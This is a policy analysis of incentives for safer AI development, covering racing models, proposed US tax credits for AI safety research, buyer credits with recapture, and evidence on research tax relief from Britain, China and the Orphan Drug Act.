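Punishment reduces unsafe development in the conflict zone, and strong punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. But if punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, punishing teams also beat unsafe teams at low levels of risk, where speed is preferable in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

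Rewards don't cause that problem because the teams that give them die out. Safe teams that accept rewards without giving any always do better. At low risk, unsafe teams then replace the remaining safe ones, which is the best outcome in the model.

The same free-riding limits what rewards can achieve in the conflict zone. A reward also helps only if it adds more speed to the receiver than it takes from the giver. In one example, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3, which lowers the risk at which rewarding teams can compete with unsafe ones from 0.78 to about 0.44. Rewards do better than punishments only when, as in this example, the giver loses a lot of speed and the receiver gains much more. When teams can do either, punishment tends to prevail.

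Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishments are stronger when there is early evidence of high risk. These conclusions apply only loosely to public incentives. A government doesn't fall behind in the race when it pays a reward, so givers wouldn't free-ride on one another, but taxpayers have to fund it.

### Paying auditors to look harder

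Certified subsidies and penalties both depend on good auditors, and auditors respond to incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the racing model to a market in which AI companies must hire a private regulator. A regulator can invest in good testing tools, losing 1 unit of profit but catching an unsafe company 60% of the time, or it can skip the investment, earn 0 and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be.

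The government can't directly tell good regulators from bad ones. It could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but this fails because companies learn to behave well when their regulator has good tools. A good regulator then finds nothing to report and has a loss of 1, while a careless one breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tools, and companies become unsafe again.

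Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose presence keeps companies safe makes a profit of 0.2, while a careless one loses the payment and makes 0. If careless regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to be larger than the profit that good regulators give up, which here is 1.

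In the model, a payment that is too generous leads regulators to invest in strict testing even where the risks are low, which is a form of over-regulation. The scheme also needs a government that can find the unsafe companies regulators missed, since otherwise it would have no reason to take any money back. The main results are for a market of 50 AI companies, but in the published version, Bova (2024) reports that the benefits are weaker with about 10, which is closer to the number building the most advanced AI models.

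### The number of developers

In Jensen's model, firms can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Resources are scarce here, so a firm can't spend the same resources on both speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds.

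The number of firms also matters. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until that number passes a critical level, when the expected value of AGI becomes negative but firms keep racing anyway. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but it raises the risk of catastrophe once the number of firms passes the critical number. A likely reason is that with few firms, winning is still worth something, so a firm with more to spend has an incentive to protect the prize as well as to win it. Above the critical number, that incentive is much weaker, and each firm faces many competitors that have also become faster.

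Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting the ones that remain. A subsidy that helps new developers enter the race would increase that number, which in this model could be harmful even if every dollar helped the firm that received it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from the prize. In the model, three laboratories choose what share of their compute goes to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. If one rule covered all three laboratories, they would jointly accept a month's delay that lowered the total hazard by 0.0025. In a race, a laboratory accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize, and a smaller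 part comes from each laboratory ignoring the risk it creates for the others.

In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of these figures is a forecast. Gan also runs a version that starts from 25%, in which the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

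In this model, subsidizing safety research can reduce the risk, but it does little about the race itself, and the laboratories cancel part of the benefit by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and no laboratory changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. If every laboratory has to use 25% of its compute for safety, the risk falls to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%.

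*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their technology. However, the threat of a future race can lead both firms to hold back now.

Openness is another way to remove the reward for being ahead. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because nobody could gain a lead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. The paper is about losing control of AI, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals might do with openly published models.

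### Where the models disagree

The models lead to different advice partly because they differ on how competitors respond to restraint. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one laboratory makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to gain, and speed up if the prize is small. Even when one of the three laboratories cuts capability research almost to zero, the other two only cut theirs from 50% to 35%. That achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Paying a single developer to be careful therefore looks much better in the first model than in Gan's.

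Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds this in a model of countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In Gan's model, making an early arrival half as valuable for winning the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as valuable raises the risk to 81%. If these models are right, a public purchase that gave one company the whole market would be riskier than one shared among several suppliers.

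Delay also isn't certain to improve safety. If safety knowledge didn't improve with time in Gan's model, delay would only leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms sometimes release products too early because they want to be first, and sometimes wait too long because they want to learn from their competitors' experiments. A subsidy that encouraged earlier release would be harmful in the first case but could be useful in the second.

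Like a subsidy, a badly designed safety requirement can lower safety, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) show in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*. If the law requires the businesses that adapt a model to invest in safety, the company that built the model may do less and rely on them. Tsoy's customers similarly did less when their provider did more.

None of these models is an empirical test. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer at selected values but didn't prove them for all cases. Han and colleagues, like Bova and colleagues, studied imaginary populations that learn by imitation, which may not describe a few large companies that plan ahead. Gan adjusted how much arriving early helps a laboratory win the prize until the model's laboratories raced at an assumed speed, so the paper can't show that the prize makes real laboratories race. The models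 are more useful for finding ways a subsidy could go wrong than for predicting whether a particular one will. Their strongest practical point is that a subsidy for general research or compute carries more risk than one that depends on the safety a developer actually achieves.

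## How would a tax credit for AI safety research work?

A tax credit for AI safety research would be based on how much a developer spends, whether or not the research makes a system safer. The two most developed proposals are both American. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one to Congress in March 2025, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published the other in a law journal in 2026. Their proposal also includes a credit for customers and a way to take money back from unsafe developers.

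### The proposal to Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit equal to 25% of a developer's spending in eight research areas: protection against attack, alignment, robustness, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years.

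According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), the group hoped to get the credit into that year's reconciliation package, a budget bill the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Axios expected Republicans to accept a financial incentive more easily than new AI rules.

Congress passed the package in July 2025 without the credit, but kept the immediate write-off for domestic research mentioned earlier. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains that the write-off, in a new section 174A, also covers software development. Research that makes models more capable got the same relief as safety research, so the law gave developers no new reason to prefer safety.

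A narrower idea is tax relief for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. This is the subject of a forecasting question in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025). When the question opened in September 2025, no American bill of this kind had moved past the proposal stage. Britain had a voluntary code that recommends independent security testing of AI systems, but giving tax relief to companies that follow it would require a new law.

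### A credit or an exemption

Haykel's imaginary developer, Matrix, earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A true credit of $10 million would lower its tax bill from $210 million to $200 million. Haykel, however, describes the credit as exempt income, and exempting $10 million would lower the bill only to $207.9 million.

The exemption is worth 5.25% of what Matrix spends on safety, about a fifth of the advertised rate. The government would have to exempt about $47.6 million of income to give Matrix the full $10 million this way. The group's original memo describes a 25% tax credit, so "exemption" may just be loose wording, but a bill would have to specify which one it creates.

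The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests an extra deduction instead of a credit. A developer could deduct a safety researcher's salary as usual and then deduct another 50% of it. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, less than half the value of a 25% credit. Its author saw more problems than benefits in the idea and didn't think it was promising.

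### Spending more than last year

The rule about exceeding the previous year's spending could determine whether a developer qualifies for a 25% credit on all its safety spending, or it could limit the credit to the increase. Haykel's example applies the 25% to the whole $40 million, which suggests the first reading.

Suppose Matrix raises its safety spending from $40 million to $41 million. A 25% credit on the total pays $10.25 million, while the same credit on the increase pays $0.25 million. If spending stays at $40 million, the credit on the total pays $10 million and the credit on the increase pays nothing.

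A credit on total spending would still pay for existing research, although Haykel argues that the rule would make it pay for new research instead. The government would pay $10.25 million for at most $1 million of new work, and a developer that raised its spending by one dollar would receive just over $10 million. Because the industry's budgets are growing quickly, most developers would probably pass the test without changing their plans.

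A credit on the total would also reward uneven spending. A developer that alternates between spending $40 million and $60 million a year would earn $15 million every second year, while one that spends $50 million every year would earn nothing for the same amount of research.

A credit on the increase is much cheaper for the government, but it gives a growing developer almost no reason to do more. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's starting point by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At 5% interest, the developer's gain is

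0.25 − 0.25/1.05 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 cents. All it really gets is a year's interest on 25 cents.

The incentive is stronger for a developer that plans to cut its safety spending next year. It won't qualify for the credit next year anyway, so a higher starting point costs it nothing and it keeps the full 25 cents. The same is true for every developer in the credit's tenth and last year, because the credit won't be available the following year. Some developers might postpone research until then.

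The United States made a similar mistake with the first version of its general research credit, which Congress created in 1981. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022) explains that the credit paid 25% of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earned a growing company 25 cents, but it also raised that average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced the company's later credits. At 5% interest, the company's net gain was about 2.3 cents.

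Congress later changed the formula. Companies can now choose a simplified credit that pays 14% of research spending above half of their average for the previous three years. Using only half the average means that an extra dollar of research spending reduces a company's future credits much less, but the government also pays for research that isn't new. The table applies a 25% rate to each rule, assuming Matrix spent $40 million in each of the previous three years.

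| Spending that earns the 25% credit | Credit if spending rises to $41m | Credit if spending stays at $40m | Value of an extra dollar to a growing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with no condition | $10.25m | $10m | 25 cents |
| All of it, if it exceeds last year's | $10.25m | $0 | 25 cents |
| The part above last year's | $0.25m | $0 | 1.2 cents |
| The part above the three-year average | $0.25m | $0 | 2.3 cents |
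| The part above half the three-year average | $5.25m | $5m | 13.7 cents |

Guenther also discusses basing the general credit on a company's research relative to its sales. A safety credit could instead compare safety spending with the developer's whole research budget. Suppose it paid 25% of safety spending above 6% of that budget, roughly the share of research compute that Anthropic estimated for its own safety work. An extra dollar of safety research would earn 23.5 cents, whether the company was growing or stable. An extra dollar of capability research would reduce the credit by 1.5 cents. Developers would have a reason to raise the share they spend on safety, although that share is an imperfect guide to how safe their systems are.

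### Publication and safety frameworks

The publication requirement is meant to spread the benefits of the research and let outsiders judge whether the credit is funding useful work. Developers could withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. The tax authorities would set standards for adequate publication.

Publishing also helps competitors, and a 25% credit may not make up for that. In the earlier example, a developer that paid $10 million for a method of detecting deception and published it lost $6 million. With a 25% credit, it would still lose $3.5 million. The credit would have to be 60% for the developer to break even.

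The safety framework is a public document that explains how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Haykel's version must include "if-then" statements, which commit the developer to particular actions once a model crosses a danger threshold. Haykel says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had working frameworks, so they would have had to do little to meet the condition.

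Neither the memo nor Haykel's explanation includes a penalty for a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it. The condition would be stronger if a developer had to show each year that it had followed its framework, and lost the credit when it hadn't.

### The plan from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the imbalance between spending on safety and on capability. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so the United States could use them without slowing its companies down. In the racing models described earlier, leaving capability research profitable is also a weakness, because a developer whose safety work gets cheaper may respond by pushing harder on performance.

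The article's proposed research credit would cover broad categories of spending. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft, lists alignment research, testing against attacks, work on making AI decisions understandable, and training staff in secure design. The draft also proposed faster write-offs and direct subsidies.

Arbel argues that the credit is meant to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, not to make up for a shortage of money. This is his reply to the objection that the leading developers are rich enough to pay for their own safety research. He compares the credit with the US tax credit for research on drugs for rare diseases, which went to an industry that already had plenty of money.

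The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the credit being large enough to change that decision, which is doubtful when paying customers want the same chips. It also depends on the research director knowing about the credit, and in a large company the tax department may receive it without the director ever hearing about it.

### A credit for buyers

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose a tax credit for people and businesses that subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate. Arbel's example is a 10% credit on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. A certified service could then raise its price by about 11% and still cost a business no more than an uncertified competitor.

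The credit would reach developers that a US research credit can't. A foreign company that does its research abroad has no US research spending to claim, but it still wants American customers. Arbel argues that American tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products, and he expects AI companies to respond the same way.

A buyer credit would also pay for safer products instead of research, so the tax authorities wouldn't have to decide which experiments were about safety. And it would reward developers for using known safety methods, which a research credit doesn't.

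Someone would have to write the test for an AI certificate, and AI safety is harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel wants the certificates to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. He accepts that nobody yet has a complete set of criteria and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. A pass-or-fail certificate also gives a developer no reason to do better than the pass mark.

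The credit could be expensive if most AI services met the standard. If Americans spent $50 billion a year on certified services, a 10% credit would cost the government $5 billion a year, even if every service would have met the standard anyway. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, which would increase sales and give developers more incentive to race.

A tax credit for buyers would give nothing to people who use free chatbots or to companies that download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, because neither group pays for the model. It would therefore favour paid services over free and open ones, regardless of which are safer.

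### Taking the credit back

Under the 2025 draft, a developer would have to repay its tax credits after a significant safety failure, and the money would fund independent safety research and better safety tests.

Eyal-Cohen has made a broader case for this in separate work. *SSRN Review Roundup Harpaz Reviews Eyal's Taxation as Public Hedging* (Harpaz, 2026) reports that Eyal-Cohen sees tax incentives as a kind of insurance, since the government absorbs part of the loss if a project fails. When a subsidised company also harms other people, the public has in effect insured the company without choosing to. Recapture would return some of that cost to the company.

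The threat of recapture is limited because a developer can lose only the credits it has claimed. A developer that has claimed $10 million a year for five years, for example, could lose at most $50 million. If delaying a release by a month reduced the chance of a serious failure by 10 percentage points, the delay would save the developer an expected $5 million in recaptured credits. Losing a month of sales could easily cost more than that.

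Recapture also falls hardest on the companies that did the most safety research. Suppose two developers cause identical accidents. One has claimed $50 million in safety credits and must repay it, while the other did no safety research and owes nothing. A developer that expects a 10% chance of losing its credits would value a 25% credit at only 22.5%.

In the 2025 draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed both recapture and tax penalties that would rise for companies that failed to meet safety standards. These penalties would have applied even to developers that had never claimed a credit. The abstract of the published article mentions recapture but not the penalties. Dropping them may make the plan easier to pass, since developers could avoid the whole system, but it would also remove the part that would have affected the least careful companies most.

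If a developer could lose its credits over any failure it reported, it would have a reason not to report failures. Taking back credits only when a developer hides a failure or breaks a stated condition would remove much of that reason. A research fund that depended on recaptured money would receive most of it after accidents had already happened.

### Telling safety work from other work

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a research credit is that safety research is difficult to separate from ordinary AI development. He and Eyal-Cohen propose audits and attestation, where someone formally vouches for a company's claims. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the 2025 draft would also require detailed records of safety work and have the IRS use industry benchmarks and its own experience of judging research claims.

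Narotzki notes that the IRS may not have the technical knowledge to administer such a credit and could need retraining or outside experts. He also lists as risks lobbying for weaker standards, loopholes, and companies moving to countries with looser rules. The risk of companies moving comes mainly from penalties, since a company can choose not to claim a credit.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research, which gets funded either way. They would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can check, then refine them later. Most tax law works this way, and it is probably the best option available. But developers might get used to the broad categories and lobby to keep them.

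Arbel also doubts that developers would cheat much. He argues that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when getting caught would damage their reputation. But a company could cheat simply by relabeling its work. Training that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research or as product development. A company that spent $40 million on such training could collect $10 million under a 25% credit by calling it alignment research. According to Guenther, economists have already warned that the general research credit gives companies a reason to reclassify other spending as research.

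### The existing research credit

Some safety research already earns a tax credit. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, covers technological research that aims at a new or improved product or process. Most of the work must be experiments to improve function, performance, reliability or quality. A developer that tests ways to stop its model from giving dangerous answers would probably qualify.

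Congress could use the same definition for a safety credit, but this would leave out a lot of safety work.

| Safety spending | Does it count towards the existing credit? |
|---|---|
| Salaries of US staff who develop new safety methods | Yes, if the work is experimental |
| Fee to an outside company for safety research | 65% of the fee |
| Fee to a nonprofit research consortium that works for several companies | 75% of the fee |
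| Rented computing power | Sometimes |
| The developer's own chips | No |
| Testing a model that is already on sale | Probably not |
| Research on governance or on how people use AI | Not if it is social science |
| Research done outside the United States | No |
| Research that someone else's grant pays for | No |

At a 25% rate, $100 of research by a developer's own staff would earn a $25 credit, but $100 paid to an outside laboratory would earn only $16.25. This is a poor rule for safety, since people usually have more reason to trust a test that the developer didn't run. Congress already makes an exception for energy research by counting fees to universities, federal laboratories and some small companies in full, and it could do the same for AI safety.

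Computing power is a bigger problem. A company can claim the credit for renting computers, but not if it is their "primary user". The rule is meant to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves. AI developers often reserve large blocks of a cloud company's chips for their sole use, and it isn't clear whether that makes them primary users. OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule in June 2026. The Bloomberg Tax column *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) agreed, arguing that the Treasury should ask who really owns and controls the equipment.

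A safety credit that copied the present rule might subsidise little besides salaries. Wages made up 70% of the spending companies claimed under the general credit in 2014, according to Guenther. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* points out that the law sets no limit on the pay that qualifies, so a safety researcher with a $4 million salary could bring in a $1 million credit. Guenther warns that companies may use research credits to pay the same people more for the same work. A safety credit would carry this risk if experienced safety researchers are hard to find.

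Where research is done affects deductions as well as credits. Section 174A covers only domestic research, and companies must still spread the deduction for foreign research over time, as Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains. A developer with a safety team in London would deduct the cost of the team's work more slowly and, under the existing definition, get no credit for it.

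Congress would also have to decide whether a developer could claim both credits on the same research. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to complement existing incentives, which suggests that developers could claim both. Suppose a developer's next $100 of research would earn the 14% simplified credit, and the developer accepts a smaller credit to keep its full deduction, as most companies do. The general credit is then worth $11.06 and a 25% safety credit is worth $19.75. Safety research has a tax advantage of $19.75 over capability research if the developer can claim both credits, but only $8.69 if it has to choose, because safety research would then lose the general credit that capability research still earns.

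### Developers that owe little or no tax

The general research credit isn't refundable, but a company can apply an unused credit to the previous year's tax or keep it for up to 20 years. At 5% interest, a $10 million credit is worth about $7.8 million today if a developer uses it five years from now, and about $6.1 million if it uses it ten years from now.

Profitable companies can run into a limit too. Under the rules Guenther describes, research credits and certain other business credits together can't offset more than about three-quarters of a large company's tax. Matrix owes $210 million, so it could use at most about $157.5 million of these credits in a year. If it already had that much in credits from other research, a new $10 million safety credit wouldn't reduce its tax this year. Such delays are fairly common. The Treasury found that companies didn't use roughly half of their research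 credits in the year they claimed them, and it estimated that credits would eventually deliver about 82% of their value.

Very small companies can also use the research credit against payroll taxes. They must have less than $5 million in annual receipts, and according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §41*, the most they can use this way has been $500,000 a year since 2023. If a safety credit worked the same way, that limit would cover a 25% credit on $2 million of research, which would help a small safety start-up but not a leading developer.

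Haykel suggests that a safety credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for loss-making developers. A refundable credit would give Matrix $10 million in cash even if it owed no tax. If the credit were transferable instead, Matrix could sell it to a company that does owe tax. At 90 cents on the dollar, Matrix would get $9 million, the buyer would keep $1 million, and the government would still lose $10 million. A refundable credit therefore gives developers more help for the same public cost, but it also sends cash to companies whose claims may later turn out to be wrong.

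Nonprofit laboratories usually owe no income tax on their research, so an ordinary credit does not directly benefit them. They could benefit indirectly if developers paid them for research and claimed the credit. The 75% rule for research consortia already gives companies some incentive to pay for shared research, but the developers choose the topics. A nonprofit that wants to investigate a developer's mistakes would probably need a refundable credit or a grant.

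## Do research tax credits buy new research or relabelled spending?

In the best studies, companies do more research when they get tax relief, but some also relabel ordinary spending as research. The proposed AI safety credits have no track record, so the evidence comes from general research relief in Britain and China and from an American tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases.

### Britain's size limit

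In August 2008, Britain opened its research tax relief for small and medium-sized firms to larger companies by raising the limit on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies that qualified could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending, or claim cash if they made a loss. Companies that did not qualify could deduct an extra 30% and got no cash.

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, used a regression discontinuity design, which here meant comparing companies just under the new limit with companies just over it. A company with €85 million in assets should differ little from one with €87 million, except that the first was more likely to get the better relief. The researchers sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before most had a reason to adjust their size, and found no unusual cluster just under the limit.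 The two groups' research spending had also been similar before the change.

Afterwards, companies under the asset limit spent about £60,000 a year more on research than those over it, compared with an earlier average of £74,000 across both groups. Eligibility also depended on sales and staff numbers, so some companies under the limit never got the better relief, and the effect on those that did was probably larger. The researchers conclude that research more than doubled and patents rose by about 60%. When they repeated the test at false limits between €71 million and €101 million, they found no comparable jump away from the real one.

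The patents are the best evidence that the research was real. A company didn't need a patent to claim the relief, and it can't get one by relabelling office costs as research. Patents at the European and American offices, which cost more to file, rose by at least as large a percentage as British ones. The researchers also found no sign that the companies' other expenses had changed, as they might have if accountants had moved costs between categories. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that the effects lasted up to seven years and that companies working on similar technology also produced more patents.

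It's much less clear that the result applies to leading AI developers. The effect was statistically significant only in industries where companies tend to be short of cash, and a company with €86 million in assets is far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Arbel himself argues that the leading laboratories don't lack money. If he is right, the British study is better evidence for a credit for safety start-ups than for one aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models.

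The difference greatly affects value for money. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that British tax relief produced about $2 of private research for each $1 of public money between 2006 and 2011. They note that earlier surveys usually find that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises the amount of research by 1% to 2%. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research and the government introduces a 25% credit on all of it. The table shows how the result depends on how strongly the developer responds, ignoring other taxes.

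| Rise in research for each 1% fall in cost | Research with the credit | Cost of the credit | New research per $1 of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $115m | $29m | $0.54 |
| 1% | $133m | $33m | $1.00 |
| 2% | $178m | $44m | $1.75 |

### China's research threshold

China gave companies a much stronger reason to relabel. Under its InnoCom programme, a company that spent a large enough share of its revenue on research paid 15% tax on its profits. The ordinary rate was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. From 2008, the required share was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

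A large company with revenue of 1 billion yuan and taxable profit of 100 million might spend 25 million, or 2.5% of revenue, on research. If it spends another 5 million on research, it reaches the 3% threshold and saves about 10.8 million in tax. If it instead relabels 5 million of office costs as research, it saves 10 million without doing any new research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used companies' tax returns to find out which of these happened. Many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold. In Chinese accounts, research is part of administrative expenses, so the researchers could also check the other expenses in that category. These dropped abruptly at the same threshold, which suggests that companies had relabelled some of them as research.

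To separate the two responses, the researchers built a model in which companies can either do more research or relabel other spending, and fitted it to data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Companies with few good research opportunities relabelled most. The median company that responded to the programme still raised its actual research by 16.4%.

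The 24.2% figure is an inference, since nobody observed companies relabelling their expenses. A company that cut its office costs to pay for research would show the same pattern in its accounts. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop in office costs was genuine, their other estimates barely changed.

In the model, a bigger tax cut produces more real research, but relabelled spending makes up a larger share of what companies report as research. At a 6% threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raises that share by almost ten percentage points. Raising a safety credit from 25% to 50% to get a stronger response could have the same side effect.

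Chen and colleagues also compare the threshold with an ordinary credit that pays for every unit of research. The ordinary credit works better when relabelling is difficult, but the threshold can work better when it's easy, because fewer companies claim and the government can inspect each one more closely. This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety, where only a few companies would make the largest claims and an agency could afford to inspect all of them every year.

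### Higher pay for the same researchers

A company can spend more on research, report it honestly and still get little extra work done. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The supply of scientists grows slowly, so much of the extra money went to people who were already doing research.

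Goolsbee calculated that ordinary estimates of what research policy achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. An apparent $100 million of new research would be worth about $67 million to $77 million. Goolsbee studied government research spending, not tax credits, but a credit that made companies compete for the same researchers should have a similar effect. The British estimate of $2 for each $1 leaves out changes in pay across the economy, although higher pay alone wouldn't explain the extra patents.

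In Goolsbee's study, employers that got no subsidy also had to pay more for scientists, which crowded out some of their own research. Most nonprofit laboratories would get nothing from an ordinary safety credit but would have to match the salaries it helped developers pay. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, part of the credit's apparent success could be researchers leaving nonprofits for the companies they used to examine.

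### Wrong claims in Britain

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has measured how much research relief goes to claims that break the rules. It picks claims from smaller businesses at random and inspects them in detail. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) put error and fraud at £1.3 billion for 2021–22. About half of the claims from small and medium-sized companies were at least partly wrong, and 30% were entirely wrong.

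To illustrate the problem, HMRC describes an agent who persuades the owner of a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The agent takes £1,600 of the £4,000 in relief, and a year later the restaurant has to repay the whole £4,000 with interest.

Error and fraud have since fallen as a share of the relief paid. The table combines figures from the 2024 report and HMRC's accounts for 2025–26.

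| Year | All research relief | Schemes for smaller companies | Main scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 5.3% | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Closer checking probably explains much of the improvement. Until August 2023, about half of claimants gave no information beyond the claim itself. HMRC then made every company describe its projects. It also increased its staff checking research claims from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500. Even so, 109 of the 334 claims it had finished checking in its latest completed random sample were at least partly wrong. The National Audit Office reports that the government's auditor qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research relief.

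For claims from large businesses alone, the rate was only 1.3% in 2023–24. An AI developer's claim would probably be closer to these than to the restaurant's, because large companies have tax departments that know the rules. That is only mildly reassuring, because HMRC's figure counts only spending that didn't qualify. A safety credit could have an error rate of zero and still produce no new safety research, if all the qualifying research would have happened anyway.

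### The Orphan Drug Act

Arbel's model for a safety credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a US law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. It originally offered a tax credit for 50% of clinical trial costs and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease.

Orphan drug approvals rose from 10 in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act to 274 between 2006 and 2015, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). Half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind, a much higher rate than among other drugs. The cost of the tax credit also grew. Tax records cited in *Costs of Human Use Clinical Trials* (Love and Palmedo, 2001) show $80.1 million in credits for 1998, and Bagley and colleagues give a Treasury estimate of $2.3 billion for 2017.

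A before-and-after count can't show what the law caused, because drug science and prices changed too. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared diseases rare enough to qualify with uncommon diseases that were slightly too common to qualify. He estimated that the law increased the annual number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68%.

The increase depended on how many patients a disease had. The published study, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), found a lasting rise in trials only for the more common of the rare diseases. For the rarest, the law produced a single batch of drugs, which the earlier draft suggests companies had already invented and shelved. Yin attributes this to the credit lowering the cost of research without adding to what a company earns afterwards. Much AI safety research has no product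 to sell at the end, so it may resemble the rarest diseases more than those for which the credit worked well.

#### The credit and the exclusivity

It is hard to tell how much of the boom came from the credit and how much from exclusivity, because the law introduced both at once for the same drugs. Yin left exclusivity out of his model, arguing that it protects less than a patent and so adds little for the great majority of orphan drugs, which companies can patent. People in the industry tend to disagree. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* describes exclusivity as the incentive most often cited as the most important to drug makers.

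Both could be right about different drugs. Exclusivity is worth most when a drug has no patent, a weak one, or one that expires early. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but for only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014. So exclusivity has probably added little for most recent drugs, unless their patents are too weak to keep competitors out.

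Comparisons with other countries are inconclusive. The European Union offers ten years of exclusivity, while tax support varies between its members, and approvals rose there too. But a company that develops a drug for American patients can also sell it in Europe, so American incentives may have caused some of the European increase.

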